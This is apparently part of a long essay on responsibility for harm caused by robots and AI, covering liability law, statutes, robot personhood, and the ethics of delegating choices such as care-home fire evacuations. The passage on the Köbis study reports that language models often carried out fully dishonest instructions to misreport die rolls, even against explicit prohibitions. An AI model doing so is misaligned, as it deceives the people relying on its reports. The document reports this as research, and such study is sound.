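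In its motion, Tesla blamed the nearest human for the whole failure, which comes close to the pattern Elish describes. The jury refused to put all the blame on McGee. Even with two-thirds of the responsibility, he is hard to see as a moral crumple zone, because he was speeding and pressing the accelerator, and had taken his eyes off the road. Vasquez, who was not controlling the speed at all, fits the description better.

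The kind of court also affected how responsibility was divided. A civil jury can assign percentages of responsibility, while a criminal court convicts or acquits each defendant. The criminal verdict does not cover a company that prosecutors decline to charge.

### Fault, defects and employment

Courts use several doctrines to decide who must compensate a victim, and one accident can involve all of them.

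Under fault-based liability, usually called negligence, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. Several people can be negligent at once. If the care-home manager ignored a sticking stop button and the nurse ignored an alarm, both may be liable for the same death. The victim has no negligence claim when everyone was careful, which is the case that troubled Matthias.

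Product liability focuses on the product's condition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A robot that cannot record a resident's refusal to be moved might well fail the second test, since a supplier could add that function cheaply. But Florida courts judge a design by the knowledge available at the time of manufacture. So although the plaintiff need not prove that anyone was careless, courts applying the risk-utility test decide much the same question as in negligence, which is whether the makers should have done something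 else.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Uber would ordinarily have been liable in a civil court for Vasquez's carelessness, however good its own procedures had been. This protects victims when the employee can't pay. But somebody must have committed a wrong, and the law does not regard a robot as capable of one. The home pays if the nurse carelessly drops a resident, but if a robot doing the nurse's job drops the resident and nobody was careless, the family can't recover anything through vicarious liability.

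### Dividing the damages

When a court finds several parties liable, it needs a rule for cases in which one of them cannot pay. The court in the Tesla case would have needed such a rule for the $129 million if McGee had not settled and had owned only $1 million.

| Rule | Tesla pays | McGee pays | Plaintiffs receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its own share | $42.57 million | $1 million | $43.57 million |
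| Joint and several liability | $128 million | $1 million | $129 million |

Without joint liability, McGee owes $86.43 million, and the plaintiffs lose whatever he can't pay. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole sum from Tesla, which may then claim McGee's share from him and will recover $1 million. The percentages are the same under both rules, which differ only in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer has no money. (Punitive damages are separate, since they punish one party's own conduct.)

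Florida uses the first rule in most cases of this kind. Making a company that was one-third responsible pay for nearly the entire loss can seem unfair, but otherwise most of the loss falls on people who were standing beside a parked car. The choice between the rules matters whenever many parties contribute to a robot, because some are likely to be small. A two-person firm that services stair-climbing motors may be largely at fault for a death and have almost no money to pay damages.

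### Statutes that settle the matter in advance

Lawsuits like these take years, and legislators have begun to rule out some arguments or assign some duties before any accident happens.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out arguments like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot. But the statute does not make anyone liable. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. An engineer can therefore still argue, as Matthias does, that nobody could have predicted what the machine would learn, as long as she presents this as an argument about foreseeability.

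Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how each self-driving car behaves when it drives itself. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car asks this person to take over, the immunity continues until a set transition period has passed, which addresses the problem of a supervisor who gets control too late to use it. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely, and hers was a test car. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the full 2024 scheme in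 operation in the second half of 2027.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including artificial intelligence, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can seek compensation from the importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The makers of Matthias's galloping robot dog would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that its behaviour was unexpected. They would still have a defence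 if the state of scientific and technical knowledge had made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law excludes that defence.

The directive also makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, and a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party was also careless. If a defective car and a distracted driver together injured a bystander in Europe, the manufacturer would owe the full compensation and would have to recover the driver's share from him. In the Florida case, by contrast, the driver's carelessness reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay by two-thirds.

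Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legislators set most of these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

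Whether or not such oversight works, the Act gives overseers some protection against becoming moral crumple zones, because a provider that gives the nurse an unusable stop button has broken its own duty. But the Act gives the victim's family no claim for damages. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI under national fault rules, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

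### Making the robot a legal person

All these statutes put the duties on people and companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an alternative, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, owe debts and lose lawsuits, even though companies have no feelings.

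In an open letter in 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected to the European Parliament's suggestion that robots could be given legal personality. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already set out the main worry in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), which was that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. A robot has no money unless somebody gives it some. If its owner puts $1 million into the robot's account and it causes $5 million of harm, the victims are left $4 million short while the owner keeps the rest of his wealth. Companies can create the same problem, but they have directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish. In 2020 the Parliament declared that artificial intelligence did not need legal personality.

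Rivers (2026), in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, revives the proposal in a form that partly avoids this objection. She defines legal personhood as the capacity to hold legal rights, bear legal responsibilities, or both, and she is concerned with existing kinds of artificial intelligence, which she presumes cannot feel pleasure or pain. For autonomous weapons, she proposes a legal duty not to direct attacks against civilians. The justification is their role as "quasi-employees" of a military enterprise. (In the other half of the thesis, she argues that sexual robots should have legal rights against violence.)

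Comparing robots with employees answers the difficulty with vicarious liability. If a robot can break a legal duty, it can commit a wrong for which its employer must pay, so the robot needs no money of its own. Rivers also wants to reform product liability because she regards these weapons as both products and persons.

A legislature could get victims compensated more simply by making an army liable for every civilian its autonomous weapons unlawfully kill, without anyone having to argue about whether a drone is a person. The proposal adds a way to classify such an attack as a breach of a duty owed to civilians, not merely as a malfunction. That may matter to the bereaved, but it may also help an army talk as though the drone had disobeyed, when officers chose to send it.

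### Rules for autonomous weapons

International negotiators have been slower than national legislators. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text.

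The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision matters greatly for who answers for a weapon's mistakes, because a treaty could oblige each state to name a responsible commander before deploying such a weapon, or to compensate victims. Under a non-binding text, a state that did neither would face criticism but would break no new legal obligation.

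### Payment, explanation and blame

Legislators can decide who pays for harm without finding anyone at fault. The British insurer that pays first and the European importer can both be liable without having done anything wrong.

The law can also require explanations, though victims may be compensated without getting one. Uber avoided a civil trial over Herzberg's death by settling, and the fullest public account came from the NTSB, which does not assign fault or blame and whose reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. New European rules give victims some ways to seek explanations themselves. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claimant has a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Under the AI Act, people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions will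 be able to ask the organisation that made them for a clear explanation of the system's role. The daughter might learn from a disclosed record what the robot detected and which rule it applied, but not why anyone thought the rule was a good one.

Blame differs from legal liability because a legislature cannot make a person deserve it. Courts do try to take blame into account. Criminal courts usually require a guilty state of mind, and Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct far worse than ordinary carelessness, which is one reason Tesla is contesting the $200 million. But a court decides only the questions that the parties put before it. Vasquez was convicted through a plea agreement, so no jury weighed her distraction against Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car. McGee would be no less reckless if the jury had assigned him 60 per cent of the fault instead of 67. Even if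 the Eleventh Circuit upholds the full award against Tesla, the judgment will not identify which of its engineers or managers, if any, acted shamefully. Relatives who want a person punished may still face the retribution gap after the company has paid in full.

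## Ethical dilemmas of handing judgement to robots

The people who run the care home have to decide in advance whether to give the decision to a robot. An insurer can compensate the daughter afterwards, and a court can order the manufacturer to hand over its records, but neither can settle whether the home should have used a robot for that decision. A robot might make fewer harmful mistakes than a nurse, spare her an agonising choice, save time and treat every resident alike, but each of these benefits conflicts with something else people have good reason to want.

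### Better outcomes or someone who can answer

The robotaxi company Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers in the same five American urban areas. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent rarer, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent rarer.

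The human figure includes drunk drivers and drivers looking at their phones. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers alone, so the result shows that the cars beat the drivers now on the road, a lower standard than beating a careful driver. The comparison leaves out freeways and who was at fault, and it cannot adjust for the time of day. The cars have not driven far enough for a separate figure on deaths. The cars can also request help from remote staff in confusing situations, so the system still involves some human judgement. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point to the cars driving only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

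None of this seems likely to reverse the result. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that correction, the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction about 74 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, the cars did worse than human drivers. Waymo's later figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a different period and a different kind of crash.

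Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, concerns software that makes recommendations but does not touch anyone. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the program simulates a panel of clinical experts, which decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis as the results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the program's scores.

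| Simulated cases | Microsoft's system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone, and generalists would normally send many of the very hard cases to a specialist. The study did not include specialist teams. It measured whether the system named the expected diagnosis, so it cannot show whether patients would have received better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. A separate study of emergency diagnosis found a narrower margin. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that a model from OpenAI was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases, and physicians in 55 per cent. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did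 better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), that model worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and the patient's manner.

The argument for choosing the better outcome is strong when the difference is this large. We cannot identify the people who escaped injury in the roughly 840 crashes that did not happen, but they would have been hurt as badly as the known victims. Insisting on a human driver so that a person can answer for each crash means accepting those injuries to other people.

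The best argument on the other side is that somebody has to answer for how outcomes are measured. Almost everyone agrees that an injury crash is bad, and each of Microsoft's cases had an expected diagnosis, but people don't agree on what outcome would be best for the woman above the kitchen. If the home scored its robot by how many residents survived, a robot that ignored every refusal could have an excellent record. Only a person who had to face the families would notice that the score left something out. So when decisions call for judgement, holding a person answerable is partly a way to find out whether the outcomes are better.

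This makes the case for robot drivers much stronger than the case for robot evacuators. Good results from the Boston hospital would strengthen the case for machines in medicine, and a lower death rate than that of careful drivers would strengthen it on the road. In the care home, it would help more to know whether residents and their families could agree on what to count. Even if they did agree, and the robot saved one more resident in every thousand fires than a nurse would, people would still differ over whether that was worth having a robot whose choices nobody could ever explain. Someone who values blame and resentment only because they make people more careful should choose the robot, while someone who thinks the daughter loses something when she has nobody to resent might want it to save more lives than that before accepting it.

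### Relief or evasion

The nurse has no good option. She can have the woman carried downstairs despite her refusal, or leave her in bed, where the smoke may harm her. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher calls a choice tragic when two obligations or values conflict and one has to be sacrificed, leaving a moral "remainder" whatever the person decides.

Danaher takes the idea of a remainder from Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. In Danaher's examples, a man who believes he married on a Friday gives up the belief when he finds the date was a Saturday, and nothing of it remains. But if he gives up a fellowship in New York to spend the summer in Aruba, he may go on wishing he had gone to New York. Danaher argues that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire, because human values do not reduce to a single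 scale and people are not interchangeable. A doctor who can save only one of two patients does not discharge her duty to one by helping the other.

Some philosophers deny that such conflicts are real. They think the doctor should work out which patient has more good years to gain, and treat that patient with a clear conscience. Danaher replies that she would still think about the other patient after doing the calculation. This shows only how she would feel, and she could feel guilty without having wronged anyone. But he says that the appearance of a conflict, or uncertainty about whether there is one, is enough for his purposes. That seems right when the question is whether people need relief.

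Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can tell themselves that the choice was not tragic, they can make it and live with the consequences, or they can hand it to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising material so that users don't have to, and many suffer for it. A machine presumably feels nothing, so handing it the choice could remove the burden. However, this works only if people do not then look for somebody to hold responsible. Danaher thinks that the responsibility gap provides the relief, and that in these cases we should sometimes leave it open.

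He limits the argument to tragic choices, and to machines that are reliable and engage with the moral trade-offs involved. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the capacity to make moral decisions.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation removes any responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, he argues, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. Their decision to use an arbitrator may be beyond reproach even if they dislike the ruling. This is a fair reply to Di Nucci, but it does not establish all that Danaher wants, because responsibility has passed to the arbitrator, and the farmers can ask him for his reasons. When a robot decides, there may be no one to take on that responsibility.

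The critics' best argument may come from Williams himself. In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), he suggested that only people who are reluctant to do morally disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of avoiding them when they are unnecessary. A nurse who dreads overriding a refusal will look for a way to avoid it. She might ask the woman again, or wedge wet towels under the door and ring the fire brigade to ask how far away they are. If the robot treats both options as scores, and nobody at the home is troubled by either, there is less to prompt anyone to look for a third.

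Danaher could answer that dread is useful only to someone with time to act on it. A nurse alone with a fire and a corridor full of residents may have none, and may spend years blaming herself for a choice that nobody could have made well. Danaher also fears that people will punish her simply because they would have chosen differently. This is a strong reason not to blame her, but the home could act on it without a robot, by promising its staff in writing to stand behind any reasonable decision. This argument gives the manager much less of an excuse, because he had months to think about fires and could have gone upstairs and talked to the woman.

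Danaher considers the objection that machines make tragic choices more visible, since engineers have to write the trade-offs down. He accepts that they can, but says we might sometimes prefer an opaque system, which combines many considerations without revealing how it weighs them. In the care home, this would spare the manager from knowing how much a refusal counted. But such opacity is hard to reconcile with Danaher's requirement that people be confident that the machine engages with the trade-offs. To gain that confidence, the manager could stage 100 fires twice, with and without a recorded refusal, and see how often the refusal changed the robot's decision. If it changed three decisions, he would know roughly how little a refusal counted. By installing the robot he would be approving that weighting, and so would take back the responsibility that the opacity was supposed to remove.

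It would help to know whether nurses who had handed over such decisions suffered less in the following years. Some might suffer more, because they had stood by while a machine did something they thought was wrong. Danaher makes a philosophical argument and offers no study of this. Even if delegation did bring relief, people would still disagree about whether the nurse's guilt was an injury the home should have prevented or a proper response to what happened to the woman.

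### Efficiency or temptation

People delegate more often for convenience than for relief. A manager could never finish writing rules for every resident, staircase and type of fire, and would leave out the case that mattered. Giving a robot a goal, such as clearing the building as fast as possible, and letting it work out the rest is far quicker, and also covers situations nobody foresaw. The danger is that a goal lets people ask for something they would be ashamed to state openly.

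In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether people are more dishonest when they delegate a task to AI. Participants reported die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, which they instructed by writing explicit rules, such as "if the die shows two, report six", by choosing the examples it would learn from, or by setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

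| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing its training examples | About half |
| By setting its goal | 12 to 16% |

Writing the rule about twos and sixes means spelling out a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit does not, even if the machine then reports the same numbers. This is probably much of the explanation. But the researchers labelled one end of the dial "profit", and some participants may have taken that as permission. The sums were also small, and participants could see no victim. A manager choosing how a robot will treat 60 residents might be more careful, or might face far more pressure to cut costs.

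In further experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people, but the machines were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions on cheating in the task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would not affect the results for the dial, which concern what people asked for.

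A human subordinate can act as a check on a manager in a way that a machine may not. If a manager told a night porter to fetch the lightest residents first to improve evacuation times, the porter might object, tell a relative or quietly ignore the order. A robot with the goal of clearing the building quickly might fetch the lightest residents first without being ordered to.

People may also delegate because they expect to escape the consequences. In Feier, Gogoll and Uhl's laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), people who delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated to a person. Gogoll and Uhl's earlier paper, *Rage against the machine* (2018), appears to conflict with this, since its participants were reluctant to give machines tasks that affected a third party, and observers took a rather critical view of those who did. Both results could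 be true if people disapprove of handing such tasks to a machine but find it hard to punish someone for harm done through one.

Danaher calls the same temptation agency laundering, a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target antisemitic audiences. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity. Yet it had chosen to use the system and earned money from the advertisements. Danaher replies that if nobody ought to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, delegating it does not let anyone escape responsibility they ought to bear. He concedes that people will pass off ordinary choices as tragic ones, and wants organisations to show publicly that a choice is tragic before they delegate it.

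The care home would have trouble passing that test. The nurse's choice is tragic partly because the manager put only her on the night shift. Two more staff might have carried the other residents out while somebody sat with the woman and asked what she wanted. If understaffing creates the tragedy, a robot that relieves everyone of the choice also makes it easier to leave the home understaffed.

The home could reduce the temptation by requiring explicit rules for the choices that matter most and recording who set each goal and when, though this would be slower. Repeating the dial experiment with participants' names attached and somebody else's safety at stake would show how much these precautions are needed. If honesty recovered, setting goals would pose little remaining risk. If it recovered only partly, people would still disagree about how much an honest manager should have to tolerate slower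 and clumsier methods because a dishonest one might misuse the dial.

### Consistency or discretion

A nurse may, perhaps without noticing, respond a little faster to a resident who jokes with her than to one who complains. Such favouritism is hard to defend, and in a fire it could lead to a death. A robot that applies the same policy on every floor would not show it. People whose lives are at stake in a decision have a strong claim that it should not depend on which nurse is on duty or how tired she is.

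Consistency, however, is hard to define. Danaher gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and the debate that followed showed that a system generally cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once.

Suppose a robot labels the residents of two floors "frail" or "sturdy" and leaves the frail ones in bed until last. On each floor, 60 per cent of the residents it labels frail would die if moved, as would 20 per cent of those it labels sturdy.

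| | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled frail | 75 | 25 |
| Labelled sturdy | 25 | 75 |
| Would survive a move | 50 | 70 |
| Would survive, but labelled frail | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

The label "frail" means the same thing on both floors, so in one sense the robot treats everyone alike. But a resident upstairs who could safely be moved is about four times as likely to be left until last as one downstairs. The engineers could even out these errors by changing the labels on one floor, but then "frail" would no longer mean the same thing on both. Someone has to choose which kind of equality the robot will apply every time.

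The case for discretion goes back at least to Aristotle, who argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be written in general terms, and that in a case the lawmaker did not foresee, a fair judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. A modern version of the argument is that a person affected by a serious decision is owed a decision-maker who can understand her situation and make an exception for her.

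This claim is quite persuasive in care. The woman's file may state that she refuses to be moved. The nurse may remember that she said so in the week after a painful accident with the hoist, and that she has lately been talking about a christening in the spring. A robot that checks one box in the file would miss this, but a more capable one could read years of notes and put the same facts together, perhaps better than an agency nurse on her first shift. So the claim cannot rest on the idea that machines can only process boxes. It is strongest when nobody has written down or thought of the reason for an exception before, such as the way the woman grips the nurse's sleeve.

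The case for discretion is weaker in surgery. Suppose a surgical robot finds, halfway through an operation, that the patient would benefit from a larger procedure than the one she agreed to. Delay would not endanger her. A surgeon who had talked to her at length might be confident that she would want it done at once. But he might be wrong, and she would wake to find that he had removed something without asking. A strict rule to stop and ask would mean a second operation for some patients, but it would protect all of them from a surgeon who wrongly assumes he knows what they want. Many patients would have good reason to prefer the rule.

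When soldiers make exceptions in using force, it matters whether they spare people or kill them. In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, George Orwell recalls not shooting an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war would have let Orwell shoot, and a machine that attacked every lawful target would have killed the man. But soldiers also make exceptions out of anger or fear and kill people the law protects, which a machine that reliably kept to the law would not do. An army could therefore value discretion to spare lawful targets while allowing no discretion to attack protected people.

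In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that any such general right exists. He finds insufficient support for it in arguments based on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on treating them as individuals, or on wider social effects. He would usually prefer a right to a *well-calibrated* machine decision. Huq is writing about state decisions on matters such as bail and welfare payments, where mistakes can often be corrected. European data protection law relies on this possibility when it lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. That remedy can help someone who has lost a benefit, but not a patient whom a robot has already cut open or a soldier whom a drone has killed. If people have a claim to human judgement over irreversible physical acts, someone must exercise that judgement before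 the robot acts.

A care home could investigate how often its nurses use their discretion well by reviewing the exceptions they made over several years and asking an independent panel which were wise and whether some residents got more of them than others. The case for the robot would be stronger if most of the exceptions were favouritism, and weaker if most were responses to things that no record contained.

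But suppose the robot made exactly the exceptions that the best nurse would make. On one view, the woman would have lost nothing, because no one could have treated her better. On another, she was owed a decision by someone who knows what it is to be frightened and to die, and a machine that reaches the same answer does not give her that. Counting good and bad exceptions could not settle this. The first view seems right for most decisions in a care home, such as the order of the morning baths. The second is harder to dismiss when a decision may end her life, and residents may well disagree about it. The home could have asked her view last winter, when she told the staff that she did not want anyone to haul her out of bed.

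## Partner or instrument: what a robot is to its user

Even when all the residents of a home have agreed to the robot, they need to know why a particular person should answer for what it does. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Sebastian Köhler agree that people must answer because robots cannot, but they give different reasons. Nyholm holds that people answer for a robot as the senior member of a partnership answers for what the partners do together, while Köhler holds that they answer for it as a handler answers for a dog.

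### The child and the bank robber

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) begins with two crashes in 2016. One of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". Three months later a man died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla expressed sympathy but emphasised that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on who supervises the car.

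Nyholm ranks agents by what they can do. The simplest kind pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, like a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules. The next level is supervised agency, in which some authority can stop the agent or take over from it. The most advanced agent can understand criticism and defend or change its conduct. Nyholm places self-driving cars at the supervised level, along with small children.

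Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a child whose parent tells it to rake the leaves and watches to see that it does so properly. He says that the parent and child are acting together, even though the child does most of the work, because the goal came from the parent. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. A self-driving car never decides for itself to go to the grocery store, so all its trips are like the raking. He concludes that we should look for the responsible person as we do when people act together.

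Nyholm's model is a bank robbery in which an adult plans and supervises, ready to give orders if necessary, while a child with a gun does most of the work. They rob the bank together, but only the adult is responsible. Nyholm applies this to two cases modelled on the crashes. In the first, a person travels in a self-driving car, watches how it drives, and would take over if necessary. That person is responsible, as Tesla maintained. In the second, the car's makers monitor it and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should, and they are mainly responsible.

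The verdict on the passenger is fair only if he can really supervise the car. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (Cañas, 2022) describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen in which drivers reacted faster and more correctly when an alarm meant they had to take the wheel than when it meant they had to judge whether the car was correcting its own error.

Nyholm concludes that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than Sparrow supposes. A gap might still arise if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of thin air, or if people could no longer stop or update a robot, but Nyholm leaves such cases for another theory.

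### What acting together requires

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that self-driving cars are supervised agents but denies that they act together with anyone. Two friends on a walk act together, but two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. Philosophers generally agree that the difference is a shared intention, but they disagree about what a shared intention is. Köhler argues that none of the leading accounts supports Nyholm's claim that people and self-driving cars act together.

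Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention commit themselves to one another. If two friends are walking together and one walks off without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert distinguishes these obligations from moral ones, but Köhler points out that they bind only agents with the capacities that moral agency requires. A self-driving car that takes a wrong turning therefore hasn't broken a commitment to its passenger, even if he swears at it.

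John Searle's account excludes robots for a different reason. He thinks that each of the friends has an intention of the form "we intend to go for a walk", and that such intentions are a basic feature of biological creatures and cannot be broken down into individual intentions. Dropping the biological requirement would not help much, because if these intentions have no simpler parts, it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a machine had one.

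Michael Bratman's account is the least demanding. On his view, Anna and Ben share an intention to do something if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they do it, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh, meaning that both plans can succeed together.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman illustrates the need for the second condition with two gangsters. Each intends that they go to New York together, but each plans to do this by forcing the other into a car. They meet the first condition, but their plans cannot both succeed.

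A passenger and a self-driving car need not meet even the first condition. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car's goal is to reach a certain address. The car can do its job perfectly without any goal that concerns the two of them. The same is true of a robot that carries a resident downstairs on the nurse's order. Nyholm's own example therefore gives Köhler the one thing he needs, a case of supervision without a shared intention. Köhler doesn't have to show that machines could never share an intention.

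Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account of acting together to cases where one party commands the other. The person in authority intends the subordinate to adopt orders as part of his plan, the subordinate intends to do so, and both know this. The chain of command changes only how their plans come to mesh, so they still need an intention to act together, which the car lacks. Miller (2025) adds in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* that authority is more than causal control. A manager has authority over a nurse because she has duties, including a duty to follow reasonable instructions. He can switch a robot off, but it has no duty to obey him.

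Nyholm could reply that he means "collaboration" in a looser sense, in which it is enough for one party to set the goal and supervise. He can use the word that way, but then he can no longer assume that theories about people who act together will identify who is responsible. The bank robbery example does not support that assumption either. An older child might well meet all of Bratman's conditions, but that is not why we blame the adult, since we would blame him just as much if he had sent in a trained monkey to fetch the cash. Köhler explains that the adult uses the child as an instrument, although a child, unlike a present-day robot, also has interests that matter morally.

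### Breeders, trainers and handlers

Köhler's main examples of instruments are working animals, such as horses, drug-sniffing dogs and cats that keep down mice, rather than simple tools like hammers. These animals pursue goals under supervision and cannot deserve blame. When one hurts somebody, we ask whether the people who bred, trained or used it did what they should have. The table lists the duties Köhler describes for attack dogs and applies them to the care home.

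| Who has the duty | With an attack dog | With an evacuation robot |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder and trainer, or the supplier | Train the dog well enough for its job, and so that a handler can control it | Test the robot on real staircases, and fit a stop button that works in time |
| Breeder and trainer, or the supplier | Warn buyers of the risks, and make sure that handlers know how to work with the dog | State how often the robot drops people, and train the staff |
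| Handler, or the care home | Check that the dog's training suits the task | Check that the tests included frail residents |
| Handler, or the care home | Keep the dog from harming bystanders, and do nothing that makes it more dangerous | Keep the stairs clear, and do not change settings in ways that add to the risk |

Köhler's account and Nyholm's lead to the same verdict in both of Nyholm's car cases. The passenger who supervises the car is its user, and the makers who update it have the duties of a trainer. Köhler's account has the advantage of not depending on whether a robot "really" acts. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using a machine governed by chance if each has a 5 per cent chance of injuring a bystander.

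Köhler thinks that the duties should be stricter for robots than for dogs. He argues that designers have more control over a machine than breeders have over a dog, and that users can also control a machine better and assess its risks better. He seems right about designers. A supplier can test a robot on ten thousand lifts with dummies before selling it, and can later correct a fault in every robot it has sold. But the claim about users is doubtful. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years, and a handler knows what a growl means. A nurse may get no warning before a robot that has always managed carpet slips on wet lino. If users know less about robots than about dogs, suppliers should bear more of the duty.

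### Recklessness and accidents

The argument for a responsibility gap relied on the claim that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. Köhler replies that this can mean two things, one of which is that nobody can predict the machine's behaviour at all. Chess programs make moves that no human player could foresee, but those moves cannot hurt anyone. An officer who sends out an armed robot knowing that nobody can predict whether or how it will carry out its task is reckless, and is responsible for the harm it does.

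More often, designers have tested a machine until it is reliable, but cannot rule out a rare failure. A well-trained attack dog is unpredictable in the same way. Köhler holds the users or designers responsible if the risk was too great for the purpose or if they neglected their duties. If the risk was low and everyone took care, he calls the harm an accident and thinks it is right to consider nobody responsible.

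Matthias and Sparrow would say that this is where the responsibility gap is, and calling it an accident doesn't prove them wrong. But the comparison with dogs gives Köhler some support. When a police dog with a perfect record bites a passer-by, people look for a careless handler. If they find none, they can accept the bite as bad luck, and few would think it revealed a gap in our moral practices.

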